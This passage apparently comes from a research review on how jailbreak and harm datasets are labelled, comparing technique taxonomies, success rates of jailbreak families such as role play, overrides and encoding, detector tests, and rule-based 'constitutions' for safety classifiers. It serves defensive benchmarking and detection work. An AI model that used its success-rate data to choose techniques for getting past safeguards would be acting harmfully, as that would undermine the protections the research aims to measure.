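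The MLCommons benchmark mostly doesn't need human labels for technique, because MLCommons makes the attack prompts itself. It assigns each attack method to the leaf of the taxonomy that matches the method's main mechanism, and every prompt made with that method gets the same label. A dataset of prompts collected from users doesn't record the method behind each prompt, so annotators have to infer the technique from the text.

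### Several labels for each conversation

In 2023, Wei and colleagues sorted jailbreaks by two proposed reasons why safety training fails. A model's other goals, such as following instructions, may compete with safety, or the training may not extend to unusual forms of a request, such as encoded text. Abhinav Rao and colleagues linked techniques to the attacker's intent.

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) at Sapienza University of Rome combined these and other schemes into a taxonomy with seven families and up to three levels of detail. They refined it on conversations from a challenge in which 48 participants from a master's course tried to jailbreak Minerva, a small Italian language model. Each participant had a two-hour session. The nine tasks included getting the model to produce biased text, give harmful information or reveal a hidden word.

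The challenge produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, averaging about three adversarial prompts each. The researchers labelled them by hand, giving each conversation every technique label that applied. The table shows how often each family appeared and how often conversations containing it succeeded.

| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
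| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Automatically discovered triggers | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

"Data poisoning" here means corrupting the conversation, for example with false premises or gradual escalation, rather than the model's training data. Cognitive overload distracts the model with complicated tasks, and in privilege escalation the user pretends to have special authority. The categories in the last two rows are outside the seven families.

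In the 110 conversations in the "no technique" row, participants asked directly for what they wanted, and seven of these attempts worked. The Sapienza labels distinguish these successes from those that involved a jailbreak technique, which most jailbreak datasets don't do. A dataset that records only success would count all seven as jailbreaks.

Conversations with at least one technique or automatic trigger succeeded 14.2% of the time, more than twice the 6.4% for those with none. This is weaker evidence about techniques than a resilience gap, because the participants chose what to try and did not send the same request with and without a technique. With only seven successes, the "no technique" rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 13%, which includes the 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation, so the challenge doesn't show that encoding helped.

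Conversations that used at least one of the seven families used about 1.9 on average. A conversation with role play and an override counts in two rows, and if it succeeds, the success counts for both families. Giarrusso and colleagues single out two techniques that together succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). One of the two, which tells the model how to begin its answer, succeeded 31.1% of the time across all its combinations, so the second technique may have added nothing.

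### Giving a detector the taxonomy

Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether the taxonomy helps a model recognise jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations and asked it to name the jailbreak technique the user was attempting, or to answer "benign" if there was none. They ran the test once with a simple instruction and once with the taxonomy in the prompt.

| Result | Conversations |
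|---|---|
| Detected both times | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without it | 2 |
| Missed both times | 18 |

With the taxonomy, the detection rate rose from 65.9% (60 of 91) to 78.0% (71 of 91). Results differed for 15 conversations, of which 13 were newly detected and 2 were newly missed. If the taxonomy had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. However, some conversations may branch from the same beginning and so not be fully independent.

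The test does not show that GPT-5 became better at telling jailbreaks from other prompts, because all 91 conversations were successful attacks. A detector that answered "jailbreak" every time would have scored 100%. A long list of suspicious techniques may just make a model more likely to flag everything. Ruling this out would require running the same two instructions on ordinary conversations, and ideally also on harmless requests that use the listed techniques.

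They also removed the tasks about revealing a hidden word, extracting the system prompt or breaking arbitrary rules, because they considered malicious intent too subjective to judge in those tasks. This excluded 94 of the 185 successful conversations. Participants in the excluded tasks tried to override instructions without necessarily asking for anything harmful, so the remaining 91 cases provide little evidence about detecting technique on its own. Those 91 may also include some of the seven successes that used no technique. "Benign" would arguably be the correct label for these if the question were about jailbreaking, but the researchers would have counted it as a miss.

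In a second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5 the conversation up to the model's final answer and asked it to name the techniques that were about to make the model comply. They then compared its list with their labels. Recall here is the share of the researchers' labels that GPT-5 also gave.

| Level of detail | Without the taxonomy | With the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.22 | 0.26 |
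| Technique | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Variant | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5 found only about a quarter of the families (a recall of 0.26). Seeing the list may have helped partly by giving it the right names, since without the list the researchers had to match its free-form answers to their categories. The categories may also be hard for anyone to tell apart. A second person's labels would help test this, since a recall of 0.4 would suggest that people struggle with the categories too, while 0.9 would suggest that the problem lies more with GPT-5.

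GPT-5 could thus often tell that something was wrong without identifying the technique as the annotators did. That may be enough for an operator who blocks every jailbreak, but building a dataset in which each technique appears with both harmful and harmless requests requires reliable labels for each technique.

### Prompts that combine techniques

The wrapper around the rumour request tells the model to drop its instructions and gives it a character to play. Under the MLCommons taxonomy, the first technique is a direct override and the second is role play. Both categories belong to the overt carriers, but the prompt can have only one. Under the Sapienza taxonomy, it gets two labels, one for ignoring the context and one for role play.

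MLCommons assigns a prompt that combines several mechanisms to the dominant one. If none clearly dominates, the taxonomy excludes the prompt and leaves it for a future version. Maple and colleagues argue that overlapping categories would count the same prompt more than once and make coverage look better than it is. They also expect that annotators would disagree more, which would make each category's success rate unstable and comparisons between releases unreliable.

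These are good reasons for a benchmark to label each prompt by its dominant mechanism, but doing so can distort the results. Suppose a test has 100 role-play prompts that succeed 40% of the time, 100 overrides that succeed 10% of the time, and 100 prompts that combine the two and succeed 40% of the time. If annotators label the combined prompts "role play", the success rates are 40% for role play and 10% for overrides. If they label them "override", the rate for overrides rises to 25%, even though the prompts and responses are the same.

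In version 1.0, the role play and template category drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and the direct override category between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. The benchmark has only 12 attacks for eight categories, one of which MLCommons left out of the results. Misclassifying a single attack could therefore change a category's score considerably.

Combinations of techniques are too common to treat as exceptions. Giarrusso and colleagues gave most of their conversations several labels, although some participants may have tried the techniques one at a time in separate messages. WildJailbreak provides clearer evidence about single prompts, since each was built to combine two to seven tactics. Excluding every prompt without a dominant mechanism could remove much of such a dataset.

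*JailBound* (2026) has a separate category for "compositional / hybrid" attacks, which combine several tactics that look harmless on their own. Each hybrid prompt therefore gets only one label, but that label doesn't show which techniques the prompt contains. If a detector misses most of the hybrids, its developer won't know whether to add examples of role play, encoding or something else.

### Techniques as building blocks

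The research organisation FAR.AI assumes that attackers combine techniques. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists 67 techniques, called primitives. They support a minimum standard for safeguards that widely available attacks should not reliably get a model to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. The list is meant as a representative sample of known methods, not a complete catalogue, and leaves out attacks that repeatedly adjust a prompt after seeing how the target responds.

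They group the primitives by the part each plays in an attack:

| Role | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | carries the harmful request and can work alone |
| Augmentation | 21 | supports the attack without carrying the request |
| Transformation | 17 | changes the form of the content, for example by encoding it |
| Follow-up | 6 | sends a fixed message after the model's first answer |

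This taxonomy extends the distinction between template and payload. A core strategy is a template with a place for the payload, and a transformation can change the payload's form. An augmentation adds another element, such as an appeal to false authority. The testers create a variant by choosing the primitives and settling details such as the wording.

A variant has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. If all of these could go together, the number of possible combinations would be:

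23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6 billion

The factor is 2²¹ because each of the 21 augmentations can be present or absent, and the 18 and 7 include the options of using no transformation and no follow-up. Some combinations aren't valid, and Timm and colleagues put the number of distinct variants at more than 100 million. The components of any combination can be described with 67 yes-or-no labels, whereas no taxonomy could give each combination its own category.

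Separate labels also let testers estimate how much one technique adds to an attack's success. If testers choose the ingredients at random, they can compare the success rates of variants with and without an augmentation, since the other ingredients roughly balance out. The Sapienza data don't allow such a clean comparison, because participants chose their own combinations.

### Choosing and comparing labels

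A taxonomy built for testing detectors may need different categories from one built for testing chatbots. *BELLS-O* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether detectors recognise a jailbreak, regardless of its effect on any particular model. Its taxonomy therefore leaves out prompts that a program optimised against one target. The remaining techniques fall into three groups: obfuscation of language and symbols, psychological manipulation, and manipulation of meaning or structure.

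The same technique can end up under very different headings:

| Technique | MLCommons v0.7 | Sapienza | BELLS-O | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | overt carrier | impersonation | psychological manipulation | augmentation, if it only sets a persona |
| Base64 encoding | encoding abuse | encoding and obfuscation | obfuscation | transformation |
| Suffix found by automated search | perturbation | automatic trigger | obfuscation | excluded if it needs repeated queries to the target |

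Automatically discovered suffixes are harder to map from one taxonomy to another than encoding attacks are. A developer who merges two datasets therefore can't match technique labels by name, just as "malicious" may not mean the same thing in both. The safest approach is to keep a detailed description of each technique and derive broader categories from it when needed.

For prompts collected from users, allowing several technique labels per prompt is better than allowing only one. If annotators record a single technique, the others are lost, whereas a dataset with several labels can still mark one as the main technique for benchmarks that need a single category. Researchers can easily avoid double counting by reporting the number of prompts separately from the number of labels.

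MLCommons's concern about agreement is harder to dismiss, but multiple labels don't necessarily make annotation unreliable. *AutoPI* (2026) labels prompt injections with a list that includes 131 detailed sub-techniques, and measures agreement with the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = number of labels in both A and B / number of labels in A or B

If one annotator chooses "override" and "role play" and another chooses only "role play", they share one of two labels, so the agreement index is 0.5. Averaged over pairs of the three annotators, the index was 0.84 for sub-techniques, 0.90 for broader techniques and 0.96 for the broadest classes. These scores are high for such a long list of labels, but the annotators appear to be runs of a language model, which may agree with one another more than people would.

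In one example from *AutoPI*, the text contained only the attacker's goal. All three annotators labelled the technique "plain command", but they split between two sub-techniques. The Sapienza annotators would probably have recorded the same text as "no technique", so even a detailed taxonomy needs a rule for prompts that contain only a request.

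## Written definitions for intent and content labels

Labels in a dataset that separates harm from technique can still be inconsistent, because annotators have to decide where harassment or crime begins. Most published taxonomies define each category in a sentence or two. Annotators then settle unclear cases by intuition, and language models do so based on what they learned in training. Several research groups have tried to replace these judgements with written rules.

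### A rule document for each category

Berlin and Swanda propose a long rule document, which they call a constitution, for each category. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines. It merges a two-paragraph public description, the labelling team's workbook and the prompt that Cisco's software used. These sources contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticising a public figure's professional performance can be harassment, so the researchers debated each contradiction and recorded a ruling.

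Under the harassment constitution, a labeller should flag a conversation only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. Berlin and Swanda describe a request for a defamatory message about a coworker as a clear case of harassment intent, although a single rumour about a colleague may not meet the third requirement. The constitution includes worked examples and rulings on edge cases to settle questions like this.

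A language model reads the constitution and the whole conversation, then gives separate yes-or-no labels for intent and content. The instructions tell it to treat the conversation purely as data, since a jailbreak in the conversation could otherwise affect the labeller too.

Berlin and Swanda run models from different companies on the same conversations to find gaps in a constitution. When the models disagree, an AI agent looks for the unclear passage and drafts an amendment, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. Qwen3Guard's developers instead turned disagreement into a third label, "controversial".

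### Two labels for a whole conversation

The two labels give four combinations:

| Intent | Content | Example | What an operator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | a user asks for the rumour and the model refuses | log the attempt and look for repeat offenders |
| no | yes | a user asks for a summary of a thread that turns out to coordinate abuse | block the summary and find out where the material came from |
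| yes | yes | a user asks for the rumour and the model writes it | investigate why the safeguards failed |
| no | no | a user asks for a farewell note and gets one | nothing |

Different operators can use different labels. The operator of a consumer chatbot may only need to keep harmful content from reaching users, while a company's security team may want to know about every harmful attempt, including those the model refused.

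The third combination can also occur when the model refuses. If a harasser pastes in a half-written rumour and the model refuses to improve it, the conversation still contains both intent and content. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that two positive labels indicate a failure only when the system itself produced or surfaced the material, so an operator also needs to record who supplied the material.

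The content label also depends partly on purpose. Under one amendment to the harassment constitution, threats quoted for reporting or moderation do not count as harmful content. If the forum moderator's pasted thread consists of such threats, it gets a negative content label even though it contains abusive words. This is sensible for an operator deciding what to block, but the labeller must first judge why the material is there.

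Labelling whole conversations helps with attacks that build up over several messages, but it can produce contradictory training labels for a detector that sees only prompts. If one model writes the requested rumour and another refuses, the same prompt gets a positive content label in one conversation and a negative one in the other. The intent label suits such a detector better because the model's answer does not change what the user wanted.

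Jailbreak techniques have their own category, "goal hijacking", so a labeller can mark the wrapped rumour request as both harassment and goal hijacking. Recording individual attack categories would require more labels.

The wrapped farewell note is harder to label. Berlin and Swanda define intent as an attempt to cause or obtain harm, so the label depends on whether the goal-hijacking constitution treats overriding instructions as a harm in itself. They withheld the constitutions because these contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour and adversarial examples. Their experiments cover only harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, not goal hijacking.

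### One benchmark under six definitions

In the first experiment, GPT-5.4 labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench. Berlin and Swanda changed only the definition it read, using definitions from OpenAI, Llama Guard 3, MLCommons and Aegis, a paragraph of their own, and the full constitution. They compared the results with human labels.

For hate speech, any two sets of labels disagreed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, they disagreed on 209 to 587 per 1,000, or about 82 to 230 of the 392 conversations. Even Cisco's paragraph, which derives from the constitution, gave substantially different results from the full document on harassment and non-violent crime.

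Two definitions that differed only on piracy would disagree on about a quarter of HarmBench, because about 100 of its 392 requests resemble one that asks how to download a copyrighted film for free. The constitution counts piracy as a non-violent crime, but none of the four published definitions mentions it.

Each HarmBench request has one of seven category tags, but Berlin and Swanda found no criteria in HarmBench's paper or code for separating the categories. Requests that would count as non-violent crime under other taxonomies are spread across the tags for illegal activity, cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, and copyright. A researcher who wants to test detection of non-violent crime has to choose which tags to combine, and the right combination would be different under each published taxonomy.

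The problem also affects people who never open the dataset. The testing tools Promptfoo and Garak include HarmBench prompts, so a company that compares detectors with these tools adopts HarmBench's category boundaries, which its staff can only guess from examples.

### Human annotators and language models

Four people also labelled the HarmBench conversations using the full constitutions. Berlin and Swanda compared a fixed group of three of them with three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The table shows how often each group was not unanimous on intent, with approximate counts out of 392 in brackets.

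| Category | Three people, per 1,000 | Three models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 (17) | 37.9 (15) |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 (118) | 84.2 (33) |
| Hate speech | 23.0 (9) | 13.5 (5) |

The differences for harassment and hate speech are two and four conversations, too few to show that models are more consistent. The difference for non-violent crime is large, but it may come mostly from piracy. In the roughly 100 piracy cases, only one of the four annotators followed the constitution and flagged the request. If that was always the same person, and they were in the group of three, piracy accounts for about 100 of the group's 118 disagreements. In that case, a short reminder that piracy counts might have removed most of the gap.

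The annotators and the models also had different tasks. The annotators had to consider every category for each conversation, and some filed a request under one category without checking whether it also belonged to another. The models labeled one category at a time, using only that category's constitution. Asking the annotators a separate yes-or-no question about each category would have made the comparison fairer.

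Berlin and Swanda argue that people cannot keep such long rules in mind. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test people with shorter or better organised guidelines. People applied written policies fairly well in another setting. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests whether image classifiers adapt to changing policies, reports human accuracy of 88% and 90% on its two test sets.

### Fewer disagreements on real conversations

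The second experiment used real conversations from WildChat. For each category, Berlin and Swanda selected 200 conversations that Cisco's system had flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that looked harmless, then weighted the results to reflect how rare harm is in normal use. Six models labelled each conversation twice, once with the paragraph and once with the constitution. The table shows some of the disagreements with Opus 4.6, per 1,000 conversations.

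| Model | Category and label | Paragraph | Constitution | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | harassment, intent | 22.9 | 0.4 | 57 times |
| GPT-5.4 | harassment, content | 47.2 | 1.5 | 31 times |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | harassment, content | 66.2 | 6.8 | 10 times |
| GPT-5.4 | non-violent crime, intent | 10.1 | 1.6 | 6 times |
| Gemini 3.1 | hate speech, content | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 times |

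The 57-fold reduction in disagreement reported in the paper's abstract is the largest of 30 such comparisons. Disagreement fell in all 30, by a median factor of about 5.5. The 57-fold figure is imprecise because its denominator is 0.4, with a margin of error of 0.3.

Models can also disagree on fewer conversations because they flag fewer. Suppose two models each flag 20 of 1,000 conversations, with 10 in common. They disagree on 20. Under a stricter definition, each flags only two, with one in common, so they disagree on two. Disagreement has fallen tenfold, but when one model flags a conversation, the chance that the other does too is still 50%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would help to separate the effect of flagging less from a real improvement in agreement.

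Something like this probably happened with harassment. With the paragraph, GPT-5.4 and Opus disagreed about content in 47 of every 1,000 conversations, so at least one model must have flagged 24 or more per 1,000. Cisco estimates that under 1% of conversations involve harassment. Much of the constitution's effect came from its exclusions, such as those for fiction with no real target and insults aimed at the AI. These exclusions seem reasonable and are useful for moderation, but they mainly help models agree on what not to flag.

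Even with the constitutions, the three strongest models had 191 disagreements across both labels. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample and found that most were ambiguous, with each model citing a different rule from the same document. In one case, a user asked how people smoke methamphetamine. GPT-5.4 classified this as an attempt to get help with drug use, while Opus classified it as a request for information. The constitution treats a similar question about software piracy as informational, but doesn't make clear whether the same applies to a more dangerous subject.

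Some disagreements arose because the models differed in how readily they treated a user as suspicious. The constitutions specify how cautious a labeller should be about flagging, but two models can apply "high" or "moderate" differently. Smaller models also made simpler errors, such as matching a harmful keyword and ignoring the exclusions. This was often why GPT-5.4 Nano flagged a conversation that Opus did not. Such conversations made up 93% of the two models' disagreements over whether to flag at all.

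### Agreement and correctness

A clear rule can lead every labeller to agree on the wrong label. The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. Berlin and Swanda compared its labels on HarmBench with those of human annotators and found that they missed 26 cases of harassment. In 17 of these, a user wanted fabricated, defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Models that followed the rule faithfully would have agreed with one another that none of the 26 were.

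After several amendments, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.65. The reported error rates imply these approximate counts:

| Harassment constitution | Found | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 14 | 26 | 6 |
| Version 1.5 | 21 | 19 | 4 |

The amendments helped, but the later version still missed nearly half of what the annotators considered harassment.

Berlin and Swanda say that labels based on the constitution match human expert judgement better than labels based on any shorter definition. Their main evidence is that, for non-violent crime, the constitution's labels and the human labels were the closest pair in the HarmBench comparison. However, the annotators had read the constitution too, which explains some of the match. If the closest pair is the one with 209 disagreements per 1,000, GPT-5.4 and the annotators still differed on about one conversation in five.

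Berlin and Swanda also treat the human labels as correct when they measure the improvement in the harassment constitution. But when they explain the pattern in the 91 cases where human and model majorities differed, they attribute it to annotators' mistakes, such as flagging political criticism of public figures. The annotators may be right or wrong in a given case, but deciding which requires a judgement that the constitution does not provide. Independent experts who had not read the constitution could provide a better test.

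Berlin and Swanda's approach is prescriptive, so every annotator should apply one stated view. Some researchers would instead keep some of the disagreement between annotators as information about how people see borderline cases. The prescriptive approach makes more sense for a company that has to enforce one policy. But agreement then shows only that annotators understood the policy in the same way, and other companies may reasonably choose a different policy.

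The evidence also comes from only three categories, four annotators and models from three companies. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in showing that its definitions are better than public ones. Outsiders can try the method, but they can't check these results without the constitutions.

### Relabelling benchmarks under a stated policy

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, use published policies from MLCommons and OpenAI. Their system retrieves three relevant excerpts, then has one language model argue that a response is unsafe and another argue that it is safe. A third gives scores from 1 to 3 for how far the response violates the policy and how much practical danger it poses:

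total = policy score + danger score

A total of 2 or 3 means "safe", 4 means "borderline" and 5 or 6 means "unsafe".

The researchers then used CourtGuard to audit existing benchmarks. When its output differed from a label, three people reviewed the case, and they changed the label only if all three agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They changed 14.67% of the labels in a BeaverTails sample (about 22 of 150) and 14.44% in a ToxicChat sample (about 39 of 270).

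Many of these labels changed because CourtGuard assesses something different, not because the original label was wrong. Some ToxicChat conversations have a harmful prompt but an empty response. CourtGuard labels these conversations safe because it evaluates the response, while the original label is based on the user's request. With separate labels for intent and content, both could be correct. Suleymanov and colleagues say that a changed label does not mean the benchmark was wrong.

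Other changes look more like corrections. BeaverTails had given the label "unsafe" to a response that described foxglove factually and warned that it is toxic. The response is safe under the MLCommons policy.

Both studies include a HarmBench request for a convincing bomb threat. CourtGuard's auditors changed the label of a response from safe to unsafe under a rule against threats of violence. The Cisco annotators split two to two on whether the request was harassment, and under the constitution it is not, because the threat has no identifiable target. The two policies don't conflict, since a threat can be violent without being harassment, but a dataset with a single "harmful" label could not show which rule applied.

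The audit also favours CourtGuard. Suleymanov and colleagues reviewed only the labels that differed from CourtGuard's, so each change turned one of its errors into a correct answer. Any mistake that CourtGuard shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. The table shows accuracy on all 1,785 examples before and after the changes.

| Classifier | Original labels | Changed labels | Gain in points |
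|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard (two rounds, GPT-OSS-20B) | 85.5% | 90.7% | 5.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 81.1% | 85.3% | 4.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.0% | 87.9% | 3.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.5% | 78.4% | 2.9 |

The other classifiers improved too, which suggests that many of the new labels are more consistent than the old ones. But CourtGuard's larger gain is not good evidence that it is more accurate. The researchers could have avoided the bias by also reviewing a random sample of labels CourtGuard agreed with.

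### Pairing a text with a policy clause

Wu and Wei put the definition into the training example. One of their datasets contains each text twice, once with a policy clause that it violates and once with a clause that it doesn't. In one example, a user asks how to hack into a former partner's social media account, and a model offers suggestions. The label is positive when the clause concerns cybercrime and negative when it concerns physical harm.

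The text is the same in both cases, so a classifier can't get both right just by recognising that hacking is bad. *Shieldstral*'s training examples also include the definition, but they don't always show each text with both answers.

Wu and Wei built 1.5 million such examples from four existing datasets, each with its own list of harm categories. For BeaverTails and the first Aegis dataset, they counted a clause as violated if most annotators had chosen it, counted it as not violated if none had, and left it out if only a minority had. For PKU-SafeRLHF, they treated every category missing from a text's list as not violated, although an annotator may have overlooked one.

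They suspect that these labels are noisier than those in their other datasets. Adding a clause specifies what the classifier should judge, but it doesn't correct the original annotators' labels. The clauses all concern kinds of harm, though a developer could extend the method to techniques by pairing the wrapped farewell note with a clause against overriding instructions, which it violates, and one against defamation, which it does not.

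### Classifiers that read a policy

Some released classifiers accept a policy along with the text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models that reason from whatever policy a developer supplies, so the developer can change the definition without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for uses where well-explained labels matter more than speed.

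When given the constitutions in the Cisco experiments, the smaller model also agreed with Opus about as well as the strongest models did in most comparisons. In a different test by Suleymanov and colleagues, it classified Wikipedia edits under the site's vandalism policy with 90% accuracy, the same as CourtGuard. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 86%.

Following several policies at once is harder. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* counts an answer as correct only if the model gives the right label under every policy it received. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. These figures look low partly because the test is strict. A model with 90% accuracy on each of seven policies, with independent errors,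 would get all seven right only 48% of the time. TechInformed reports that OpenAI acknowledges classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks.

A classifier may also receive a policy and mostly ignore it. *LPG* (2026) tests for this by deleting from the policy only the rules that a text violates, which changes the correct label from "unsafe" to "safe". The table shows how often three models gave the new correct label, along with their F1 scores under the full policy.

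| Model | F1, full policy | Called safe after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55.1% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | 36% |

The last two models are the most useful to compare because their F1 scores are similar. DynaGuard, which was made specifically to apply policies, usually still labeled a text unsafe after the relevant rule was removed. It appears to apply its own standard of harm, which happens to match many policies. The first model's 64% is harder to interpret because that model misses many violations and may have labeled some of these texts safe even before the rule was removed.

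Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy on one benchmark from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the policy's meaning stayed the same.

*SingGuard* (2026) warns of the same problem and tries to fix it in training. It edits the policy and relabels the same text each time, so the label can change to safe when an exemption is added or to unsafe when a rule is broadened. Language models propose the new rules and labels, and other models check the rules, so the training data may still contain errors the models share.

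Longer policies are also harder to apply, because one rule may depend on another. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five classifiers that accept custom policies, and found them far from reliable, particularly when rules depended on each other or introduced new concepts. This is a concern for a 300-line constitution full of exceptions. Results improved when the models evaluated each rule separately.

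The deletion test in *LPG* could also show whether a classifier distinguishes harm from technique. A developer could write one rule against defamation and another against overriding instructions, then delete the second. A classifier that makes the distinction should change its label for the wrapped farewell note from unsafe to safe and still label the wrapped rumour request unsafe.
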